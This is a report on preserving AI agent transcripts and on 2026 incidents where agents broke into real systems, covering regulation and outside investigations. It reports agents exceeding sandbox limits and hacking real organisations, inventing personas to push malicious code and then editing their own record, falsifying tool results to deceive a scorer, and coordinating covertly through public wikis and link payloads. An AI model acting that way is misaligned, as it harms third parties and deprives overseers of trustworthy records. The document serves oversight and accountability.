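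To erase the developer's code later, the company deletes the value and its salt and keeps h_2. But the company chooses what to withhold, and the missing field may be the one that matters. For example, if the developer had told the agent to collect the passwords, her identity would be central to the case.

Salted hashes could also make it possible to check the bank's transcripts under zero data retention, when the provider keeps no copy of the text. The provider could return a salt with each answer and keep only a hash of the request, the answer and the salt. If the bank later produced an edited transcript, its hash would not match the one the provider kept. This would work only if the bank were required to keep the salts, since it could otherwise claim to have lost them.

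### What storage costs

Companies also delete records to save money, but text takes up little space. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day, each with 50 steps and 100,000 tokens of text. A token takes about four bytes, and compression reduces text to a quarter of its size. Suppose also that storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, though prices vary between suppliers. The third row assumes a 200-kilobyte screenshot at every step. The last row uses the earlier figure for saving a sandbox's memory after every false alarm.

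| What the company keeps | Added per day | Stored after a year | Monthly cost by then |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each piece of text once | 0.1 TB | 36.5 TB | $730 |
| The model's full input at every step | 2.5 TB | 912.5 TB | $18,250 |
| Screenshots | 10 TB | 3,650 TB | $73,000 |
| Sandbox memory for every false alarm | 192 TB | 70,080 TB | $1.4 million |

The second row is 25 times the first because the harness saves the input 50 times during a run, and the input averages 50,000 tokens as it grows from almost nothing to 100,000. A second copy would double each figure. The estimate leaves out staff and the software that makes logs searchable, which can cost far more than the disks. A large AI company could still afford to keep a year of text, so cost is a better reason to limit screenshots and memory copies than to limit text.

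Many companies nevertheless discard most of their logs. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* reports on a 2026 survey of 450 senior IT leaders at large enterprises. Half of the organisations drop or never collect an average of 86 percent of their logs. Two thirds said that managing logs now costs more than it is worth. The enterprises spend an average of nearly $2.5 million a year on logging tools. Organisations that run AI systems also reported that their log volumes had grown sharply.

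Dynatrace, which sells software for managing logs, commissioned the survey and benefits if companies worry about these gaps. The 86 percent figure also measures the volume of logs rather than the evidence lost, since many discarded entries may be repetitive. But the article identifies a plausible cause of harmful deletions. The teams that set retention periods are usually responsible for spending, while the investigators who need the logs are on other teams. An AI company could address this by requiring its safety investigators to approve any reduction in what it records or how long it keeps records, and its privacy staff to approve any increase.

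## How have stored records exposed other incidents?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which gave other organisations a reason to search their own old transcripts. The table compares four cases that became public over the next ten weeks.

| Case | When the agents acted | Who found the evidence, and where | When they found it | When those affected heard |
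|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in evaluation transcripts | July 24 | July 27, though one was still out of reach on July 30 |
| Agents targeted real people during AISI's tests | July 25 to 28 | AISI, through a network alert and then transcripts | July 28 | GitHub heard before AISI published on August 4 |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI, in records of past runs | By August 12 | September 10 |
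| Agents left attack code in public web links | July | Outside researchers, on public websites | After September 11 | Hugging Face knew of the attack in July and heard of the links on September 21 |

### Old transcripts at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that the company began on July 23. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, looking for signs that Claude had done so from test environments that should have been sealed off. In six runs, Claude had gone on to break into real systems. Four of these runs hit the same company, so there were three victims. The two that Anthropic had contacted by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins.

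The tests ran in environments built by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected.

The earliest of these transcripts dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The records were good enough to expose the incidents within two days once someone knew what to search for.

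Anthropic explains what it looked for but not how it searched. A person who spent one minute on each transcript would need about 2,350 hours to read all 141,006, so software almost certainly did most of the searching. Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts people read or how often the search missed a case. It could estimate the miss rate by mixing in, for example, 50 transcripts known to involve internet access. If the search found all 50, it would probably miss fewer than 6 percent of similar cases. Without such a test, the six runs it found are a minimum. The search also covered only cybersecurity evaluations, so it doesn't show whether similar incidents happened in Claude's other work.

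The transcripts were most useful for showing how differently the three models had reasoned. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the system it was attacking was real, but continued the attack. In two of those runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it later concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. In another case, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the test.

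Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had false information about where they were. This explanation fits the research model's run fairly well, but it fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well because that model kept attacking after it recognised that a system was real. Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Outsiders had little evidence at the time for checking Anthropic's account. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript within a week, and was discussing a review in which METR could see all the transcripts and run the relevant models.

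### A network alert at AISI

AISI found its incident within three days because it had a second kind of record, from security monitoring. On the morning of July 28, that monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes. They found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real software project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then searched the full set of runs with automated scanning and expert reading.

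AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs were also not independent, since one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

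The alert was partly due to luck. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so an ordinary connection to GitHub would not have looked suspicious. The agent used Tor only to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Without those restrictions, the activity might have continued until someone read the transcripts. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and that general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact. It is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

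The agent had also changed some of the evidence. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the malicious code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, so anyone who saw only the edited GitHub page would have read a milder version of events. A legal commentary on Mondaq observes that the agent had helped write the record of its own conduct, and recommends independent logs that the agent cannot edit.

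AISI could use its records to test whether a mistake in the instructions explained the agent's behaviour. In some runs, the mistake led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. But the agent also took unsanctioned actions in runs where it had the correct instructions, so the mistake can explain only part of what happened.

It is still unclear from the records when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed. An agent in a test expects to meet invented companies and staff, so it may research a maintainer's background in detail and still treat him as fictional.

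Rerunning the model after telling it plainly that the maintainer is real would test whether a false belief drove the behaviour, but could not show what this agent believed at the time. According to the Mondaq commentary, the question will probably affect how investigators judge whether the operator should have foreseen the harm and supervised the agent better.

### The Medicare statistics portal

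OpenAI's search of its past runs was far larger. It covers agent tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI is using about 7,000 graphics processors to search around 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing that data would cost about $1 million a month, while a month of searching costs about $15 million. A company that plans to rely on old transcripts has to budget for searching them as well as storing them.

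In one of the runs that OpenAI found, from June 18, an agent assigned to research medical spending went to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance system. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent bypassed the block and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12.

OpenAI told Services Australia in a September 10 email that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, quotes the email at length.

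The reliability of a "no evidence" finding depends on the records and how well they were searched. Services Australia could check OpenAI's account against the portal's own logs, which OpenAI did not control. The agency's staff confirmed the flaw in the portal on September 15 and went through the logs to see whether the agent had done anything that OpenAI's email left out. The government also began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its digital intelligence agency. A briefing for the minister on September 18 still reported no sign of access to patients' records.

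The account of what happened on other websites changed as the reviews continued. In late September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agents' contacts with three other government sites as "entirely normal", with access only to public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One of the three sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Information Age's later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute shortly before it turned to the Medicare portal. By the parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites.

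At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had delayed contacting those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it should have told them much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

Kwon's reason could justify a delay of a few days, but not four weeks. OpenAI could have reported the flaw in the portal without knowing everything its agent had done, and the portal stayed online with that flaw until September 15. It is also unclear from his explanation which facts OpenAI still lacked on August 12 and who decided to wait. A record of staff decisions, of the kind Ojewale and colleagues recommend, would show both.

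Some of the later delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia read the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

### Attack code in public links

People with no access to a company's transcripts have also found evidence, because agents stored code and passed messages on public websites. On September 11, three people at the startup Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking for traces of this, they found a dozen shortened web links. Each contained a fragment of code and the address of the next link. One chain decoded into a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's internal software store.

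The group then scanned millions of links from the period of the attack and published its results on September 25 with researchers from several other organisations, including Palisade Research. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports more than 80,000 decoded payloads, pieces of code or data that the agents had packed into the links.

Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched material from its own investigation and described them as duplicates of ones it already had. This is good evidence that they are genuine. Hugging Face had known that the agents used link shorteners, but it had not known about this list of links. The links contained some of its access keys and had been public for more than two months. By then the keys no longer worked, because Hugging Face had revoked them in July.

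A recovered program does not prove that anyone ran it. For example, if a payload was written to copy a file from a server, the agent may never have started it, the program may have crashed, the server may have refused the request, or the copy may have succeeded. The program's text is the same in every case, so an investigator needs the program's output, the server's log or the copied file to tell which happened. The match with Hugging Face's evidence narrows the possibilities for some payloads, but it does not establish that each one ran or did what its author intended.

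The size of the collection is also a poor measure of the attack's scale. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 attacker actions between July 9 and 13, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. The company reconstructed these actions from its own logs and from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine. One payload can lead to many actions, and an agent may write twenty versions of a program before one works, so neither figure can be used to confirm the other.

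SC Media also describes a smaller collection that is better evidence of what the agents did. A security team found two public repositories that the agents had used for storage and retrieved 510 of the 544 files listed there, including command output and files copied from Hugging Face. Output is stronger evidence than code because it suggests that a command returned something. But these agents had falsified some of their tool results, so an investigator would still want to compare the output with Hugging Face's logs. The upload times also span less than nine hours of an attack that lasted about 108 hours, and much of the activity in those nine hours went through other channels.

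Motive is the hardest thing to establish from public traces. SC Media reports that the agents were apparently trying to get the answers to the test, but METR, which had their chains of thought, found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Swarm traces reports that one agent labelled stolen credentials "LOOT". The label shows that the agent thought the credentials were worth collecting, but not what it wanted them for.

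### Incidents that outsiders found first

In early September, researchers found that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis to help each other with a web research test (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). Three of those researchers then linked the same kind of agents to an attack on RubyGems, a public repository of software packages.

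*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) reports that agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages on May 11. The researchers attribute the packages to OpenAI's agents partly because the tasks overlap with those on one of the wikis. The packages contained an attempt to steal users' keys, but the researchers do not know whether it succeeded. They spoke to RubyGems, but they had no access to the agents' chain of thought and worked only from packages that anyone could download.

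Another researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site on May 13, two months before the main attack. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that researchers told Reuters the probing went beyond what OpenAI's August report described. It adds that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after others made them public.

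Such discoveries provide a check on a company's search of its own records. If outsiders find an incident that the company has not reported, the company may have missed the run in its search, still been investigating it, or chosen not to publish. The public traces cannot show which of these happened, but the company's own records could, if they include when its staff first opened the relevant transcript.

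This check depends on knowing which company to ask. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, published five investigations of agents on the public internet between September 23 and October 14. *Incident Investigations* lists two of them as "Model and operator unknown". In one, agents appear to have searched five archives of historical newspapers through a public website scanner. In the other, agents used public web services to analyse a jazz recording for a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and split some of their code across 42 web addresses. The traces show the task in some detail but don't identify who set it.

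An AI developer could help by searching its transcripts for those exact addresses, which are unlikely to appear in any unrelated run. A match would identify the operator almost immediately. Finding no match would be weaker evidence, because the developer may have deleted the transcript, and outsiders could not check that it had searched properly.

The developer may also never have had a transcript. In a third investigation, Transluce traced attempts to get past website restrictions to agents built on several named models, including GLM 5.2, which can be downloaded. When someone runs a downloadable model on their own machines, only they have the transcript.

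## What do laws and standards require?

The companies in these cases could search old transcripts because they had kept them, which few laws would have required. The European Union (EU) will require logs from AI systems it classes as high-risk, but not before December 2027. For the most powerful models, European and American laws mainly require developers to report serious incidents and document how they manage risk.

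### Logs for high-risk systems in Europe

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its use could seriously affect people's safety or rights. High-risk systems include those used in sensitive fields such as hiring, education and migration, and those built into regulated products such as toys. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while the coding and test agents in the 2026 incidents normally would not.

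Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs serve three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, supporting the provider's monitoring after the sale, and monitoring the system in use. The article prescribes particular fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The provider of a hiring agent must decide for itself which events to log. For example, a log of only applications and scores would not show what the agent had read before it rejected someone.

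Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for at least six months, as far as they are under its control. Article 26(6) gives the same duty to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If an employer runs the hiring agent on its own machines, the provider may have no logs and the duty falls on the employer. Article 21 allows national authorities to demand the provider's logs.

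Six months is a minimum, and the period must also suit the system's purpose, although data protection law may require a shorter one. In the 2026 cases, six months would have covered the April transcripts that Anthropic searched in July, but not the oldest runs in OpenAI's search, which date from November 2025. The provider must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator looking into the hiring agent after a year might have its full documentation but no record of its actions.

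None of these articles requires the logs to be tamper-evident.

The logging duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them with a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the package took effect on July 27, 2026. The duties now start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as the hiring agent, and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus also clarified the scope of this exemption, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Some hiring agents may therefore run for years after 2027 without having to keep logs.

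### Reporting an incident before altering the system

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and at the latest 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first.

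Under the same article, the provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction is the act's closest equivalent to a rule on preserving evidence.

Suppose the hiring agent has been rejecting qualified applicants because of their ethnic origin. The provider's engineers may want to retrain the model immediately to see whether the problem disappears. If they overwrite the old version, nobody can test it again. Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authority before retraining. But it does not require the authority's consent or a copy of the old version, so the provider could retrain the model an hour after informing the authority. The article also applies to the AI system and does not mention transcripts or associated files.

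Article 73 is outside the chapter whose dates the Omnibus postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems start later, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

### General-purpose models

The models behind the 2026 incidents come under a different part of the AI Act. This part covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 55 adds duties for the most powerful ones, which the act classes as posing "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

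The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives a deadline in days and a retention period, neither of which Article 55 specifies.

| Kind of incident | First report after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
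| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It has to describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's outputs, the inputs that contributed to them, and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. It must keep this information for at least five years and its model documentation for at least ten.

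A company could hardly describe those inputs and outputs without a transcript, so the code's signatories have a strong reason to keep transcripts. But the five-year retention rule covers only what a company gathers about a serious incident. If a monitor misses a dangerous run, the company can delete the transcript after 30 days without breaking this rule.

OpenAI signed the code. On July 20, 2026, it identified its agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face, so a five-day limit would have expired on July 25. It is less clear whether the limit applied, because Article 55 binds companies only for models they have placed on the EU market, and most of the agents ran on the unreleased research model. OpenAI might therefore have had to report to the AI Office only on the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

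Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission could use these powers to obtain the transcripts behind an incident report if the company still has them.

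### California, New York and Illinois

California was the first American state to regulate the most powerful models in this way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Some of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

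A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the form for the 15-day report, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The form does not require the developer to submit or keep a transcript.

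The act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

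The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, as far as the published reports show, so only the last category seems plausible. Agents did falsify tool calls to deceive the test's scorer, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking skill, not of deception. But the falsifications were small, and a company could argue that they did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Under SB 53, the developer makes this judgement first. If it decides the incident doesn't qualify, officials may never see the evidence behind that decision.

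Large developers must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the same office, every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. A developer that redacts a document the act requires it to publish must explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the redacted text for five years. This retention rule does not cover the transcripts on which the document relies.

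Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, though the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. SB 53 also protects employees with safety responsibilities who report a violation of the act or a serious danger to the public. Their reports could reveal missing evidence, but deleting a transcript is not in itself a violation.

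New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires safety disclosures and incident reports similar to California's and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterward. The amended act instead follows California's text, which has no such requirement.

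Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Large developers must also send the agency regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

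The most important addition in Illinois is an outside audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From January 1, 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the act. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. An auditor could ask to see how a developer investigated a flagged event, which gives the developer a reason to keep a record of the investigation. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

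These deadlines are shorter than the four weeks OpenAI took to tell Services Australia about the breach of the agency's Medicare portal. But under the state laws, incident reports go to officials, so even a prompt report might not have reached the agency.

### Bills in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23. It would require developers to report a critical safety incident to a new Commerce Department official within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred.

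The bill defines such an incident much more broadly than California's law does, because loss of control and unauthorised access to weights would count even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would very likely have counted as a loss of control, although the bill does not define that term.

Its rules on outside checks address several of the problems METR had at OpenAI. Large developers would need an annual audit, and the auditor would have a right of access to all records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work. The developer could still require auditors to work on its premises and could restrict copying and note-taking. It would have to keep the full audit report for as long as it had a model in use, plus five years.

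The bill would also require companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to be assessed by a licensed outside organisation. The assessments would cover internal use of models as well as public releases. At least every six months, the assessor would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, and it would have to describe any limit on its access.

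The bill has not advanced far. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would also let stricter state laws stand, which the July bill would have overridden. By December 1, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had published only an outline. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

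A narrower bill from Republican Nathaniel Moran deals mainly with reporting. It would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, an announcement from his office.

### Standards for AI logs

Laws often leave technical detail to standards bodies. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, is the most relevant standard here. It sets requirements for logging events and includes an information model for organising the recorded data. Companies are meant to use it with a risk management system. Its published abstract does not mention retention periods or protection against tampering.

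National standards bodies voted on a draft standard for AI system logging between November 2025 and February 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* now lists the text as a final draft, and DIN, the German standards body, lists it with the year 2026. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations, plan to publish the European version in June 2027.

The same organisations are also drafting a European standard, *prEN 18229-1*, to support the AI Act's logging rules. They opened the draft for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish the standard in May 2027. It is not yet a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has formally accepted as a way to meet a legal requirement. If it gains that status, providers who follow it can presume they meet the requirement it covers, and Article 12 would then have something close to a list of fields to log. On the current schedule,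 providers would have about six months after publication to adapt their systems before the logging duties begin.

### A securities rule that specifies the record

American stockbrokers have had much more detailed duties for decades under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, which specify what a record must contain and how a firm must store it. Rule 17a-3 requires the record of a customer's order to include its terms, the account, the times the firm received and executed it, the price, and the person who accepted it. Rule 17a-4 requires firms to keep these order records and their business messages for three years and their main ledgers for six. The records must be easily accessible for the first two years.

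From 1997, firms that stored these records electronically had to use write-once storage. Since January 2023, they have been able to keep a complete audit trail instead. Suppose a broker executed an order at 10:02 and later tries to change the recorded time to 9:58, when the price was better. Write-once storage prevents the change. A system with an audit trail may allow it, but must record who made it and when, and must be able to recreate the original.

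The audit-trail option is more practical for records that staff often correct, and it doesn't tie firms to one kind of hardware. It is weaker when the firm wants to deceive the regulator, because the firm runs the system that records the changes. The SEC does not require firms to send checkpoints to outside witnesses, so an administrator with full control might be able to rewrite a record and its history.

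The rule also requires each firm to name a senior executive or an outside party who has access to the electronic records and promises to give them to the SEC if the firm does not. An outside party with independent access would have been useful in the Hugging Face investigation, in which METR could request data but could not retrieve it itself.

A record can be incomplete even when a firm stores it properly, as has happened under these rules. Many brokers discussed business on WhatsApp and in private text messages, which never entered their firms' systems. Between 2021 and 2024, the SEC fined more than 100 firms a total of more than $2 billion for failing to keep these messages. An AI company has the same problem when agents communicate through an unsanctioned message board or a public wiki.

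### Agents used only inside a laboratory

The table lists the main rules, including the federal bill for comparison.

| Rule | Who is bound | What they must record or report | How long they must keep it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6), from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs of events | At least 6 months | National authorities |
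| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | No period in the article | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models; the code binds only signatories | Serious incidents, with causes and failed safeguards | 5 years under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
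| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical incidents; large developers also summarise risks from internal use | 5 years for text redacted from published documents | State officials, who may share incident reports with other authorities |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | Safety disclosures and critical incidents | No period for transcripts | State oversight office; the public sees the disclosures |
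| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Developers of the most powerful models; audits only for large ones, from 2028 | Critical incidents, risks from internal use, audit results | Separate rules for audit results; no period for transcripts | State officials and auditors; the public sees part of the audit results |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced; not law | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical incidents, risks from internal use, audit results | Audit reports while a model is in use, plus 5 years | Federal officials, participating states and auditors; the public sees redacted audit reports |
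| SEC rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | Stockbrokers | Orders, messages and accounts | Usually 3 or 6 years | SEC and other securities regulators |

California's law already covers agents that a company uses only internally, and Illinois' law will from January. Both laws require large developers to summarise the catastrophic risks of internal use. But developers can summarise only the risks they know about, so an honest summary from OpenAI in June 2026 could have omitted the agents' message board.

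The EU's AI Act has less effect inside AI laboratories because it generally excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. A company that uses a released model internally still has duties for that model, but it may have none under the act for a research model it never releases, even if that model is more dangerous than any on the market.

Only the securities rule requires storage that prevents or records later changes, and it does not apply to a company merely because it develops AI. None of the AI laws in the table requires a tamper-evident log of what an internal agent did, or sets a minimum period for keeping the agent's transcript.

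A legislature could close most of this gap with a short rule requiring large developers to keep the transcripts of internal agents that can run commands or reach a network, perhaps for a year, and to send the regulator a daily checkpoint. This would be cheap and would keep the content confidential.

A technical requirement in law can soon become outdated, as the SEC's requirement for write-once storage did. The rule could avoid this by requiring that an outsider be able to detect any later change, and letting companies choose the method. A more difficult problem is that a company required to keep evidence against itself may record less. The rule would also need a minimum list of fields, as rule 17a-3 has for a stockbroker's orders, and an auditor who can compare the transcripts with a separate count of the agents' runs.

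## Can outsiders and courts rely on records that the developer holds?

Laws now in force generally leave transcripts with the developer. So when an agent causes harm, the company that may be at fault holds most of the evidence, chooses what others see, and is the first to explain it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI before suing it on November 16, 2026. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the company responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The incidents were not necessarily successful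 attacks, and the allegations are unproven. OpenAI says it published a detailed report, notified the organisations affected and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Outsiders would need the records to judge whether the unreported incidents were trivial.

### METR's proposal

METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on July 28, 2026, the day before its researchers first visited OpenAI. The Decoder describes two groups of questions in it. The first covers the behaviour: which models took part, under what conditions, with which safeguards, and how their reasoning changed along the way. It also includes whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers causes, such as whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and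 whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

Investigators can use transcripts of the incident to answer many questions about behaviour but few about causes. METR therefore wants outside researchers to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data with AI classifiers. Suppose a classifier finds that agents opened forbidden files in 400 of 100,000 training tasks, and that the automated grader gave full marks in 390 of those. This would suggest that training had taught the agents to open such files. To test this, the developer could retrain a model without the 400 tasks and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR recommends such experiments, known as ablations, for the most thorough investigations.

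Access to the models can also clear a developer of suspicion. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone does not establish that a model is misaligned, because the model may have acted for a benign reason. In most published cases where researchers looked further, they found such a reason.

METR prefers that independent researchers lead these investigations, but would accept an in-depth review of an investigation by the developer. A review is weaker because the reviewer starts from questions and searches that the developer chose. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, while its own investigation at OpenAI lasted only six days on site. It suggests narrower investigations to establish basic facts sooner.

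### The companies' objections

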